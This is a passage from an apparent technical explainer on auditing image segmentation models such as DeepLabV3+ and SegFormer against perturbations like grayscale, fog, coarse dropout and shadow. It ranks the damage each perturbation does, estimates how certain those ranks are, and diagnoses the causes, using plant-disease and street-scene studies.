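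GAM also becomes uninformative if every model scores very low on the same corruption. When *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* applied it to object detectors, two kinds of motion blur and a depth-based fog lowered every detector's worst score so much that GAM barely separated good detectors from bad ones. For segmentation, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, found a very high correlation between GAM and the mean score over all corruptions, and GAM tracked scores in real bad weather slightly better than the mean did. Either number can therefore rank models, but ranking the perturbations requires the drop in score for each one.

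### The ranking in the plant study

Chaurakoti and Kar used PlantSegV3, a collection of photographs of diseased plants taken outside the laboratory. The original version covers 34 host plants and 69 diseases. They trained on 7,916 images and kept 1,247 for validation, using a laptop-class graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

Chaurakoti and Kar tested a model that combines DeepLabV3+ with a diffusion refiner. The refiner raised mIoU from 0.692 to 0.704 in the first round of training. They then retrained the model with an extra loss term for outlines and applied 18 perturbations to its test images, one at a time. On clean images, the retrained model had an mIoU of 0.7066 and a Boundary-F1 of 0.2225.

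| Perturbation | mIoU | Drop in mIoU | Relative drop | Boundary-F1 | Drop in Boundary-F1 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 0.4481 | 0.2585 | 37% | 0.0920 | 0.1305 | 59% |
| Fog | 0.6246 | 0.0820 | 12% | 0.1300 | 0.0925 | 42% |
| Coarse dropout | 0.6476 | 0.0590 | 8% | 0.1735 | 0.0490 | 22% |
| Shadow | 0.6740 | 0.0326 | 5% | 0.1902 | 0.0323 | 15% |
| Noise | 0.6821 | 0.0244 | 3% | 0.1921 | 0.0304 | 14% |
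| Blur | 0.6857 | 0.0209 | 3% | 0.1933 | 0.0293 | 13% |
| Perspective | 0.6906 | 0.0160 | 2% | 0.1948 | 0.0277 | 12% |
| Darkening | 0.6951 | 0.0115 | 2% | 0.2099 | 0.0126 | 6% |
| Lower contrast | 0.6966 | 0.0100 | 1% | 0.2108 | 0.0117 | 5% |
| Motion blur | 0.6984 | 0.0082 | 1% | 0.2044 | 0.0181 | 8% |

The other eight perturbations changed mIoU by less than 0.006. They were two gamma changes (which mainly alter the mid-tones), brightening, higher contrast, horizontal and vertical flips, a mild elastic warp, and an affine change (some combination of shifting, rotating and scaling).

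Grayscale did the most damage, more than three times as much as fog. Fog, dropout and shadow ranked second, third and fourth, with clear gaps between them. The perturbations ranked fifth and lower differed little in the damage they did.

The choice of score affects the size of the measured damage more than the ranking. The first seven perturbations are in the same order under mIoU and Boundary-F1, while motion blur moves from tenth place to eighth. Fog lowers mIoU by 12% and Boundary-F1 by 42%. In fog, the model still found most of the diseased area but placed far fewer outlines within one pixel of the truth. That may be acceptable to a grower who wants to know what share of a leaf is diseased, but it would be a much bigger problem for a researcher who tracks the edge of a lesion from day to day.

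### Weak points in the plant ranking

Grayscale may have pushed the model's mIoU close to the lowest value normally seen. Suppose a task has two classes, and lesions cover a tenth of all pixels. A model that marks everything as background then has an IoU of 0.9 for the background and 0 for the lesions, so its mIoU is 0.45, almost exactly the plant model's score in grayscale. Chaurakoti and Kar do not report the share of diseased pixels, so this is only an illustration, and a Boundary-F1 of 0.09 suggests that the model still found some lesions. Reporting the IoU of the disease class separately would show how well the model could still segment lesions and keep an easy background from making a large failure look moderate.

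At the other end of the list, the affine change raised mIoU by 0.0046 and Boundary-F1 by 0.0072. Geometric changes alter the true mask along with the image, so they can make the task easier. For example, zooming in enlarges small lesions, and rotating the image can leave empty corners that are easy to label as background. A negative drop is therefore not necessarily an error, but a difference of about 0.005 can have nothing to do with robustness.

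The clean score is uncertain by about the same amount. Elsewhere in the paper, Chaurakoti and Kar list the same combination of DeepLabV3+ and refiner, after the same outline-focused training, with a clean mIoU of 0.7114 instead of 0.7066 and a Boundary-F1 of 0.2194 instead of 0.2225. Because one score is higher and the other lower, the two tests probably used different saved versions of the model or different settings. With 0.7114 as the baseline, the affine change would cause a tiny drop in mIoU instead of a gain. The order of the 18 perturbations would stay the same, since a different baseline adds the same amount to every drop.

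Some of the labels contradict the measurements. Chaurakoti and Kar rate the model's sensitivity to vertical flips as "Medium" and to darkening as "Mild", although darkening lowered mIoU more than twice as much. They also give vertical flips a higher priority for retraining. The labels seem to come from two separate scales, one for the ten ranked perturbations and one for the other eight. The drops in mIoU are a better guide than the labels for choosing augmentations.

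Chaurakoti and Kar conclude that changes in appearance, such as colour and light, do more damage than geometric ones. This holds only for the settings they used, which they don't state, and a steeper perspective could have ranked much higher. They also ranked the perturbations on only one of their three selected models, but used the ranking to decide how to retrain all three. The ranking is based only on the refined masks. Scoring the rough masks too would have shown whether fog causes errors in DeepLabV3+ itself or in the refiner that follows it.

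### How severity decides the rank

The fog, dropout and shadow in the plant study could each have been stronger or weaker. The grayscale result therefore shows only that removing all colour is worse than the particular fog used, since a thick enough fog would hide the lesions completely.

Kamann and Rother's measurements show how strong this effect can be. For each of their five kinds of noise, they calculated the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the original image with that of the added noise, so a higher ratio means a cleaner image. The table shows the average ratio and the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ with Xception-71 over the first three severity levels on Cityscapes.

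| Kind of noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise, stronger in dark areas | 17.8 | 50.2 |
| Speckle | 13.8 | 41.2 |
| Shot | 10.7 | 19.4 |
| Gaussian | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| Impulse | 8.6 | 10.8 |

The two columns are in the same order. The model has a higher mIoU under camera noise than under impulse noise, but the test images also contained far less camera noise, so a ranking based on mIoU alone does not show which kind is more harmful at equal strength.

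The same severity level can also represent different perturbation strengths on different datasets. At level three, Gaussian noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.8 on Cityscapes and 12.4 on PASCAL VOC. Level three on PASCAL VOC is thus only slightly noisier than level one on Cityscapes, where the ratio is 13.2. This difference probably partly explains why Kamann and Rother found that noise did less damage on PASCAL VOC.

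Many testers use only a middle severity level. Agnihotri and colleagues used level three of five because earlier work had found level one too weak and level five too strong. Testing one level saves computing time, but level three fog is not necessarily equivalent to level three noise.

A more informative approach is to test every perturbation at several severities and plot the drop in performance against severity. If the curve for fog lies above the curve for shadow throughout the range users expect, fog is the bigger problem. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on severity, and the auditor should report where they cross.

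Curves do cross in practice. When Kamann and Rother removed the part of DeepLabV3+ that gathers context at several scales, the model became clearly worse on clean street scenes, but it did better than the complete model from the third level of speckle noise upwards. The curves for two perturbations of one model can also cross.

The auditor can also use the curves to find how strong a perturbation must be to lower mIoU by, say, 0.05. For fog on a road, that strength can be given as a visibility in metres, which an engineer can compare with weather records. An average over the levels is easier to put in a table, but it depends on their spacing. Testing 18 perturbations at five levels takes 90 runs through the test set, compared with 18 runs at a single level. This is practical for most models because it involves no training. Schiappa and colleagues tested 17 perturbations at five levels on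 two datasets, which produced 595,000 images.

**Matching by image distance.** The other approach is to adjust the settings until all perturbations change the images by the same amount. The simplest measure is the root-mean-square difference between the old and new pixel values. Converting the leaf green used earlier, (60, 140, 40), to grayscale changes it by about 50 steps out of 255. Fog with a transmission of 0.61 and a fog value of 200 changes this one pixel by the same amount. But grayscale removes the whole difference between that green and the lesion brown, while the fog leaves 61% of it. If a model does worse in grayscale than in fog matched this way, the kind of change is a better explanation than its size.

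Pixel differences are a crude yardstick, however. Shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large difference that nobody would notice. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares images by their content instead. It passes both sets of images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and takes a list of $d = 2{,}048$ features for each image. It then compares the features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two lists are:

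$$k(a, b) = \left(\frac{a \cdot b}{d} + 1\right)^3.$$

If $u$ and $u'$ are features of two different clean images, $v$ and $v'$ are features of two different perturbed images, and a bar means the average over all such pairs, then

$$\mathrm{KID} = \overline{k(u, u')} + \overline{k(v, v')} - 2\,\overline{k(u, v)}.$$

The first two terms measure how similar the images are within each set, and the last term measures how similar they are across the sets. The value is close to zero if the Inception features of clean and perturbed images don't differ systematically.

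An auditor using KID would first calculate it for grayscale, which has no setting to adjust. They would then vary the fog density, dropout block size and shadow darkness until each perturbation had the same KID as grayscale, before comparing the drops in segmentation performance.

The result still depends on which image features affect Inception's output. If a classifier relies heavily on colour, grayscale will produce a large distance, and the auditor will then choose very thick fog to match it. Inception also uses small copies of the images, in which a few early lesions may disappear. KID is therefore useful as a second check, but the settings should mainly reflect the conditions in which people will use the model.

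### How certain is each rank?

A different set of test photographs would give slightly different drops, and perturbations with similar drops might swap ranks. Bootstrapping estimates how often this would happen without new photographs.

The auditor first saves the counts of correct and incorrect pixels for every image under every condition. In the plant study, the auditor would then draw 1,247 images at random from the full set of 1,247, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Adding up the counts for this sample gives a new clean score, 18 new perturbed scores and a new ranking. After repeating this a few thousand times, the auditor can report how often each perturbation came first, second and so on.

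Every draw must use the same images for the clean and perturbed scores. A photograph of a badly lit, half-hidden leaf lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels when the drop is calculated. If the test set contains several pictures of the same plant, or neighbouring frames from one drive, the auditor should draw all the images from a plant or drive together. Otherwise, near-copies count as independent evidence and the ranking looks more certain than it is.

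Chaurakoti and Kar give no error bars, but a rough calculation shows which of their ranks are likely to hold. It assumes that the score is an average over images and that the difference between an image's scores under two perturbations has a standard deviation of 0.10. With 1,247 images, the standard error of the average difference is $0.10/\sqrt{1247} = 0.0028$, and the 95% margin is about 0.0056. Grayscale, fog, dropout and shadow each lead the next perturbation by more than that, but none of the perturbations from fifth to ninth place does.

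If the standard deviation were 0.15, the margin would be 0.0083, slightly more than shadow's 0.0082 lead over noise, so even fourth place would be in doubt. The top three places would be secure in either case.

Bootstrapping over images accounts for only one source of randomness. The placement of blocks and shadows is also random, and retraining the same design would produce a somewhat different model. In the plant study, Chaurakoti and Kar trained DeepLabV3+ on the full training set and on 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of it. Its clean mIoU varied between 0.711 and 0.717 with no clear trend, and was lowest with all the data. Retraining alone therefore seems to change clean mIoU by about 0.005, although the drops under perturbation may vary less. An audit of one finished model can ignore variation between training runs, but a claim about DeepLabV3+ in general should be based on several trained copies.

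### Other models and other images

Kamann and Rother tested 12 models on Cityscapes with the same 19 corruptions, so the corruption rankings can be compared across models. The most and least damaging corruptions hardly change. Snow is the worst for five of the models and some kind of noise is the worst for the other seven, while realistic lens blur is the mildest for all 12.

The middle of the list is much less stable. Fog is the sixth-worst corruption for ICNet, a network designed for speed, and only the sixteenth-worst for GSCNN, a network that processes outlines separately. ICNet lost 38.6 points in fog and GSCNN lost 13.0. Part of this difference may come from the software, because Kamann and Rother ran ICNet and PSPNet in a separate implementation. Among the other models, fog still ranges from eleventh to sixteenth place.

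Changes in colour strength produce a similar spread. They lower PSPNet's score by 48.2 points and GSCNN's by only 10.2, though their clean scores are similar (78.8 and 80.9). A developer who had tested only GSCNN would have had little reason to worry about colour.

Changing one component of a model can make it less robust. Kamann and Rother replaced the multi-scale part of the Xception-71 model with a module that an automated search had optimised for clean accuracy. The clean score rose from 78.6 to 78.8, but the score under impulse noise fell from 10.8 to 2.8. They also found that replacing atrous convolutions with ordinary ones made several versions of DeepLabV3+ more vulnerable to blur on Cityscapes, but not on PASCAL VOC. They attribute the difference to the small, distant objects in street scenes, which are rare in PASCAL VOC.

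The choice of models and images can even change which perturbations do the most damage. Schiappa and colleagues tested mostly newer and larger models on a dataset of everyday photographs and found them fairly robust to noise and weather, but less robust to blur and compression.

Song and colleagues provide evidence on SAM 3, which three of their seven methods use with text prompts that name the classes. They averaged the results over eight sets of aerial images and used one fixed setting for each corruption. Two of the three have clean scores that allow a sensible drop, in percentage points of mIoU:

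| Corruption | SegEarth-OV3 | ROSE-SAM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Motion blur | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Stripes | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Fog | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Lower resolution | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Shadow | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Noise was the worst corruption for all seven methods. Shadow was the mildest for the two in the table but the second worst for ActiveSAM, which uses the same SAM 3 model in a different procedure. So the order can differ even between methods that share a model. But the scores for several corruptions are less than a point apart, and Song and colleagues give no margins of error, so some of these rankings could be due to chance.

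Fog and shadow both did much less damage than noise in these tests, whereas both did more damage than noise in the plant study. The two studies differ in subject, models and severities, so it is impossible to say which difference reversed the order. The fog in these tests was a uniform pale grey layer and the shadow was a single ellipse, and stronger versions might have ranked higher.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* makes a larger comparison between datasets, but it compares models rather than perturbations. Models with high clean scores on Cityscapes usually had high clean scores on ADE20K too, but their GAM scores on the two datasets were only weakly correlated. A model that is robust on street scenes may therefore be much less robust on other images, even if its clean score is high on both.

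A published ranking thus helps in choosing which perturbations to test, but it is a poor substitute for the tests themselves. Someone who wants to use a plant model on a new crop should measure the drops in performance again with that model and labelled photographs of that crop, which requires no new training.

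## Finding out why each perturbation hurts

A model can lose accuracy on an altered image for two reasons. The image may no longer contain the information the task requires, as when a brown lesion and a green leaf turn the same grey. Or the information may still be there, but the model learned during training to rely on something the perturbation changes. An auditor should identify the cause before attempting a repair, because retraining can teach a model to use other features but cannot restore details the image has lost.

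### Missing information or learned reliance

The most direct test is to train a new model of the same design on altered images only, and see how well it can do on test images altered in the same way. If $R_p$ is the new model's score under perturbation $p$, the original model's drop splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_p = \underbrace{(S_{\text{clean}} - R_p)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{(R_p - S_p)}_{\text{learned reliance}}.$$

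In the plant study, for example, grayscale lowered mIoU from 0.71 to 0.45. If a model trained on grey photographs reached 0.68, missing information would explain 0.03 of the drop and reliance on colour would explain 0.23. If it reached only 0.50, missing information would explain 0.21 and reliance on colour 0.05. Chaurakoti and Kar did not train a model on grey photographs alone, so the drop they measured fits either case.

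Both models need the same training scenes, masks and training time. Both should start from random weights, because pretrained weights are usually learned from colour photographs and would favour the original model. Training several copies of each with different random seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance.

Even then, the split is an estimate. A larger model or longer training might extract more from the same altered images, in which case the test overstates how much information is missing. The test can also understate this amount if the alteration reveals the correct segmentation, as fog shaped using the correct masks might.

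A low score alone is weak evidence that information is missing. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) reduced Cityscapes images to outline drawings and trained DeepLabV3, the predecessor of DeepLabV3+, on them. The model scored 55.8% mIoU on other drawings but only 13.4% on the original photographs. A photograph contains everything in the drawing made from it, so the low score must come from the model's training.

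The test requires a full training run for each perturbation, so it makes sense to reserve it for the perturbations at the top of the failure ranking. Measuring which information the trained model relies on takes less compute. Heinert (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, does this with test images that keep only shape or only texture, including for segmentation models for Cityscapes and ADE20K. This method can show which kind of information a model favours, but not how well the same design could perform without that information.

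### Grayscale

Mütze and colleagues also ran the training test for grayscale. They trained DeepLabV3 and a small SegFormer from scratch, several times each, and both trained and tested them on grayscale images. The two models are similar in size, with 15.9 and 13.7 million weights. They avoided any augmentation that changes colours because it would have made the comparison less clear. For a further comparison, they removed brightness and kept only hue and saturation.

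| Dataset | Model | mIoU, full images | mIoU, no colour | mIoU, no brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | DeepLabV3 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 59.9 |
| Cityscapes | SegFormer | 66.4 | 64.5 | 58.8 |
| PASCAL Context | DeepLabV3 | 45.5 | 45.4 | 36.1 |
| PASCAL Context | SegFormer | 43.6 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| CARLA | DeepLabV3 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 71.0 |

Removing colour lowered the models' scores by at most two points on any of the three datasets. On CARLA (a driving simulator) and PASCAL Context (everyday photographs), the change was smaller than the variation between training runs. Removing brightness lowered scores much more.

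Grey street scenes therefore still contain nearly all the information these models can use. When an ordinary model does badly after a change in colour, the likelier explanation is that it learned to rely on colour. PSPNet's large drop in Kamann and Rother's colour test may be an example, although some of their images had stronger colours, not weaker ones.

Segmenting plant lesions may depend more on colour than segmenting street scenes does. Cars, people and roads have typical shapes and positions, whereas a lesion can appear anywhere on a leaf, at any size and with an irregular outline. Some symptoms, such as early yellowing, consist mostly of a change in colour.

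Another experiment by Mütze and colleagues supports this explanation indirectly. They smoothed away the texture in their images while keeping the main edges, then trained DeepLabV3 with and without colour. On Cityscapes, colour now added 3.5 points instead of 1.0. It added 5.2 points on CARLA and 2.3 on PASCAL Context, where it had made almost no difference before. Colour is thus more useful when there is little texture, and many lesions are fairly smooth patches. But these results may not carry over to plants, so only a plant model trained on grey photographs could settle the question.

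An auditor can get a first answer without training any models. For each test photograph, they calculate the difference in average grey value between the true lesion and the leaf tissue around it. They then compare how much performance drops on photographs with a large difference and on those with almost none. If the model fails mainly where the grey values match, missing information is a good explanation. If it fails just as badly on dark lesions that are clearly visible in the grey image, it has probably learned to depend on colour. Texture complicates the comparison, because a lesion with the same average grey as the leaf may still have visible spots or rings.

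Chaurakoti and Kar remark that their models still depend partly on colour after retraining. This could be because some lesions are invisible in greyscale, or because the models had too little training on greyscale images.

### Fog

Fog changes the numbers that enter a network's first filters. A filter multiplies neighbouring pixel values $I_k$ by its weights $w_k$ and adds up the results, $z = \sum_k w_k I_k$. For pixels at the same distance, the fog formula turns this into

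$$z' = t\,z + A\,(1 - t)\sum_k w_k.$$

The weights of an edge-detecting filter sum to roughly zero, so the last term disappears and fog multiplies the response by the transmission $t$, which weakens the outlines. A filter that responds to overall brightness has weights with a positive sum, so fog shifts its output towards the value it would have for plain fog.

The next layers can turn a weak response into none at all. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation, both recorded during training. A common next step sets negative values to zero. If training used clear images, the recorded values suit clear images. Take the dark car on the road from the earlier fog example, and suppose that the recorded average is 30 and the standard deviation is 40:

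| | Clear | Fog, car at 50 m | Fog, car at 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of an edge filter | 100 | 61 | 14 |
| After batch normalisation and removal of negative values | 1.75 | 0.78 | 0 |
| After divisive normalisation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The first layer removes the outline of the distant car, although the image still contains a difference of 14 steps. A real network has many filters with different settings, and some of them might keep the outline. In denser fog or at a greater distance, the difference falls below one step, and the image itself no longer contains the outline.

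The last row shows an alternative, divisive normalisation, which compares each response with the responses around it:

$$y = \frac{z}{b + \sum_s g_s |z_s|}.$$

The network learns the constant $b$ and the weights $g_s$. The table uses $b = 10$ and assumes that the weighted sum of the neighbouring responses equals the response itself. Because fog weakens the neighbours too, the normalised response to the distant car falls by only 36%, compared with 86% for the raw response.

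Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024), in *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, measured both effects of fog on Cityscapes. As synthetic fog thickened, average brightness rose, while contrast in brightness and in colour fell. They define contrast as $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/\mu$, where $\mu$ is an image's average brightness and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its brightness or colour values, so fog lowers contrast both by reducing $\sigma$ and by raising $\mu$. If the car at 50 m and the road around it fill equal areas, fog reduces the difference between them by 39% but the contrast by 59%. In the example they show, a U-Net trained on clear daytime images made steadily worse predictions as the fog thickened.

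They also compared a U-Net with four divisive normalisation layers to one without them. These layers added only 1.8% more weights, but the model with them scored better in every condition they tested, with the largest gains in images with low light or low contrast. Both models segmented the same images, so missing information can't explain the difference. This supports the idea that poorly adapted responses inside the network cause part of the damage.

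The loss of edge responses also helps to explain why fog lowered Boundary-F1 so much more than mIoU in the plant study. On Cityscapes, Mütze and colleagues compared a model trained on shape and colour with one trained on texture and colour. Within four pixels of a boundary between classes, the shape model labelled 56.5% of pixels correctly and the texture model 37.2%. Shape is thus particularly useful near boundaries, and texture and colour can do little there to make up for edge responses lost in fog.

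An auditor can separate the effects of brightness and contrast by testing each alone. In *On the Structures of Representation for the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Lehman, Temel and AlRegib (2020) used Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption software to alter images from PASCAL VOC 2012. Their ordinary DeepLabV3+ model had an mIoU of 69.1 on the unaltered images, or 74.1 when it combined predictions from several image sizes.

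| Severity level | mIoU, brighter | mIoU, lower contrast | mIoU, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 67.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 34.5 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 60.5 | 14.0 | 34.0 |

Raising the brightness did fairly little harm, even at the highest level, whereas severe loss of contrast made the model almost useless. But loss of contrast does not fully explain the harm done by fog. In the standard settings, the contrast corruption keeps 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the original contrast at the five levels, while the fog keeps between 40% and 25%. With level-five fog, which leaves about 25% of the contrast, the model scored 34.0. With contrast lowered further, to 20%, but no fog, it scored 55.0.

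Much of the additional damage probably comes from this software's random cloud pattern, which adds false texture and edges to the image. Only the roughness of the cloud changes between levels three and four, yet the score drops from 54.0 to 49.5. Depth-based fog has no such pattern. An auditor who uses the cloud version could easily blame lost contrast for errors that the clouds cause.

Lehman and colleagues also found that, across the corruptions, the model more often mislabelled an object as background than as another kind of object. When it confused two kinds, it tended to assign the label that was more common in the training images. The typical error with a car in fog or a faint lesion would therefore be to miss it.

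Another check is to run unlabelled foggy images through the network and recalculate the averages and standard deviations in its batch normalisation layers, leaving everything else unchanged. This requires no new training. If the score in fog rises sharply, much of the drop came from averages and standard deviations that suited only clear images. If it hardly changes, the auditor should look for a cause in the filters or in the loss of information.

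The training method *FIFO* (2022) also treats fog as a problem inside the network. It extracts the trace that fog leaves in the network's features and penalises differences in this trace between clear and foggy images. It also penalises differences between the masks predicted for a clear image and its synthetic foggy copy.

### Errors inside and outside an altered region

Coarse dropout and shadow change only part of an image, so the location of the errors is a clue to their cause. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, describe such changes with one formula:

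$$x' = c(x)\cdot M + x\cdot(1 - M).$$

This extends the earlier dropout formula to any corruption. $x$ is the original image, $M$ again marks the altered region, and $c(x)$ is the image with the corruption applied everywhere.

The researchers score the two regions separately. If $r_i$ is 1 when the model labels pixel $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, the accuracies are

$$A_{\text{in}} = \frac{\sum_i M_i\,r_i}{\sum_i M_i}, \qquad A_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_i (1 - M_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i (1 - M_i)}.$$

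The pixels outside the mask are identical in the original and altered images. If accuracy falls there, the altered region is harming the network's predictions elsewhere in the image. Some of the drop may be due to missing information, since a half-covered object is harder to recognise, but a large drop across the unaltered pixels suggests that the model is handling the change badly.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested 14 models on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. They divided each image into 256-by-256-pixel squares and altered each square with a probability of 50%. The table lists accuracies for four of the models at the highest severity. SegFormer-B1 is a transformer model, and the other three are mainly convolutional.

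| Model | Clean | Brightness, inside / outside | Snow, inside / outside | Noise, inside / outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 66.0 / 78.6 | 21.1 / 74.5 | 42.2 / 77.7 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet | 80.6 | 64.8 / 73.0 | 22.3 / 66.1 | 16.3 / 58.1 |
| BiSeNet, ResNet-101 | 82.3 | 53.7 / 74.1 | 19.8 / 68.2 | 22.4 / 70.7 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 49.1 / 71.6 | 11.6 / 60.4 | 15.6 / 59.8 |

With noise in about half the squares, DeepLabV3 lost more than 22 points of accuracy on unaltered pixels, and SegFormer-B1 lost about three. Across all 12 convolutional models, accuracy outside the noisy squares ranged from 43.4% to 70.7%, while the two SegFormer models reached 73.0% and 77.7%.

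The transformer models also did much better inside the noisy squares, but they had no clear advantage inside the snowy ones. Heavy synthetic snow may hide so much that no model could recover the scene, or both kinds of model may share a weakness to snow. Training both kinds on snowy squares would show which explanation is right.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues think the SegFormer models benefit from self-attention because it lets them use clean parts of the image. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other parts of their design, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of self-attention. The size of the altered area also mattered. When snow covered only a small part of the image, two versions of DeepLabV3 did about as well as the SegFormer models, but their errors rose faster as the snow spread.

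### Coarse dropout

Some of the damage from dropout follows directly from the number of hidden pixels. Suppose a lesion class has 1,000 pixels, blocks hide 100 of them, and the model labels the hidden ones as background. Even if it labels every other pixel correctly, the IoU for the class can be no higher than

$$\frac{900}{900 + 0 + 100} = 0.9.$$

If the blocks also lead the model to mark 100 healthy pixels as diseased, the IoU falls to $900/1100$, about 0.82. The limit of 0.9 applies only if the auditor scores hidden pixels against their original labels.

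The same arithmetic can show whether hidden pixels alone could explain a measured drop. Suppose, for illustration, that lesions cover a tenth of the pixels in the plant photographs and that the model's clean IoU is 0.50 for disease and 0.93 for everything else. This gives an mIoU of about 0.71, close to the real figure. If the model labels everything behind the blocks as background and its other predictions stay the same, the blocks would have to cover about 27% of each image to cause the 0.059 drop that Chaurakoti and Kar measured. If the blocks covered much less, they must also have disturbed the predictions around them.

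*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng and Li, 2026) scores DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes images with a black rectangle placed at a random position, and reports the hidden area for each test. The second column of the table is a rough estimate of what mIoU would be if the model lost only the hidden pixels. It is the clean score reduced by the hidden share. The class names are based on the assumption that the classes are in the usual Cityscapes order.

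| Area hidden | mIoU expected from hidden pixels alone | mIoU measured | IoU, person | IoU, truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 77 | 78 | 79 |
| About 8% | 71 | 66 | 68 | 17 |
| About 15% | 65 | 58 | 66 | 10 |
| About 25% | 58 | 41 | 50 | 8 |

The measured scores are lower than the estimates at every level, and the gap widens from 5 points to 17. The gap is most striking for trucks, whose IoU fell by more than three quarters, even though a randomly placed rectangle that hides 8% of the image should hide about 8% of truck pixels on average.

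The model may have labelled part of the black rectangle as a truck. Rare classes are very sensitive to this kind of error. Suppose an image has a million pixels, 3,000 of them truck, and the rectangle covers 8% of the image. If the model labels a tenth of the rectangle as truck, it adds almost 8,000 false truck pixels, and the IoU for trucks falls to about 0.25 even if every visible pixel is labelled correctly. Cheng and Li do not report which classes the model assigned inside the rectangle, so this is a guess, but an auditor could check it by counting the truck pixels predicted there.

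Many small holes can be even more harmful than one large one. In *Instant Video Models*, Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025) tested DeepLabV3+ on driving videos from a computer game. They divided each frame into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and blacked out each block with a probability of 10%. The model's mIoU fell from 0.406 to 0.060, and the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 90% to 16%. Since about 90% of the pixels were still visible, the model must have mislabelled at least four fifths of the visible ones.

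Turning whole frames black with the same probability lowered mIoU only to 0.369. Both tests hid about a tenth of the video, so the amount of missing information cannot explain the difference. A person could easily see past the small black squares, and a model trained on them could probably learn to. This model had not trained on them, and they added sharp edges to every part of the scene.

Dutson and colleagues then added small modules, called adapters, that let the network draw on earlier frames. In its simplest form, an adapter replaces each feature $z_t$ in frame $t$ with a weighted average,

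$$\tilde{z}_t = a\,z_t + (1 - a)\,\tilde{z}_{t-1},$$

where $a$ is between 0 and 1. More advanced versions use a small network to choose $a$ separately for each feature, so they can keep the old value where the new one looks unreliable. The original model's weights stayed fixed. With adapters, mIoU under the same block dropout rose to 0.405, almost exactly the original clean score.

Earlier frames often contain the missing pixels. If blocks are chosen independently in each frame, the chance that a block is black three times in a row is one in a thousand. But the researchers trained the adapters on videos with black blocks, so the adapters may simply have learned to suppress the disturbance.

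An auditor could separate the two effects by showing the adapted model the same damaged frame several times in a row, so that the earlier frames would add no information. If the score still recovered, the adapters must have learned to cope with the blocks.

### Shadow

A moderate shadow weakens contrast but leaves most of the information in place. But if a very dark shadow reduces pixel values to 5% of their originals, a difference of 50 steps shrinks to two or three, and camera noise can easily hide it.

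Shadows can also create edges where no object ends. In the fog example, the car has a value of 40 and the road 140. A shadow that halves these values leaves the car at 20 and the road at 70, a difference of 50. Where the shadow's edge crosses the empty road, the value drops from 140 to 70, a difference of 70. The false edge is therefore stronger than the real outline of the shaded car, and a model that depends on strong edges may follow it instead.

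Colour can help to tell a shadow from a lesion. With the leaf and lesion colours used earlier, moving from leaf to lesion raises the red value from 60 to 150 and lowers the green from 140 to 90. Moving from a sunlit leaf into shadow lowers both, to 30 and 70. A model can therefore separate the two by comparing the channels, but not by detecting a drop in green alone.

A model can also mistake a dark surface for another class. The shaded leaf has a grey value of about 52, close to the value of about 54 for dark brown dead tissue (70, 50, 35) in full light. If the model has learned that dark patches on leaves are usually dead tissue, it may mark the healthy shaded leaf as diseased. On a street, it might mistake shaded pavement for darker asphalt.

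Cheng and Li's darkening test affected some classes much more than others. At the middle level, IoU for roads fell only from 98 to 93, while buses fell from 88 to 18 and walls from 70 to 20. They also added noise to imitate a camera at night, which may have contributed to these drops.

The closest evidence on local brightness changes comes from Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues, who brightened squares instead of darkening them. At the highest severity, accuracy outside the bright squares fell by 10 points for PSPNet and by about two for SegFormer-B1. Changing the lighting in one part of an image can therefore cause errors elsewhere in it. In the plant study, shadow lowered mIoU almost three times as much as darkening the whole image. False edges could explain this, but so could a shadow setting that was darker than the whole-image one.

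An auditor can find out why shadow hurts a segmentation model by applying the same darkening factor in three tests. The first darkens the whole image, the second darkens a region with a sharp edge, and the third darkens the same region with a blurred edge. If darkening the whole image causes most of the damage, the model is probably sensitive to low brightness. If only the sharp-edged shadow does much harm, the edge is the likely cause.

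The auditor can also score a narrow band along the shadow's edge separately from the rest of the shaded area, and count which classes the model assigns in each. Errors that cluster in the band suggest that the model is mistaking the shadow's edge for a real boundary. If a large part of the shaded leaf turns from healthy to diseased in the predicted mask, the model is probably treating darkness as a symptom.

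## Retraining on the worst perturbations

The repair step of an audit is targeted augmentation. The auditor applies the top-ranked perturbations to training images and continues training the model on them with their original masks, so no new annotation is needed.

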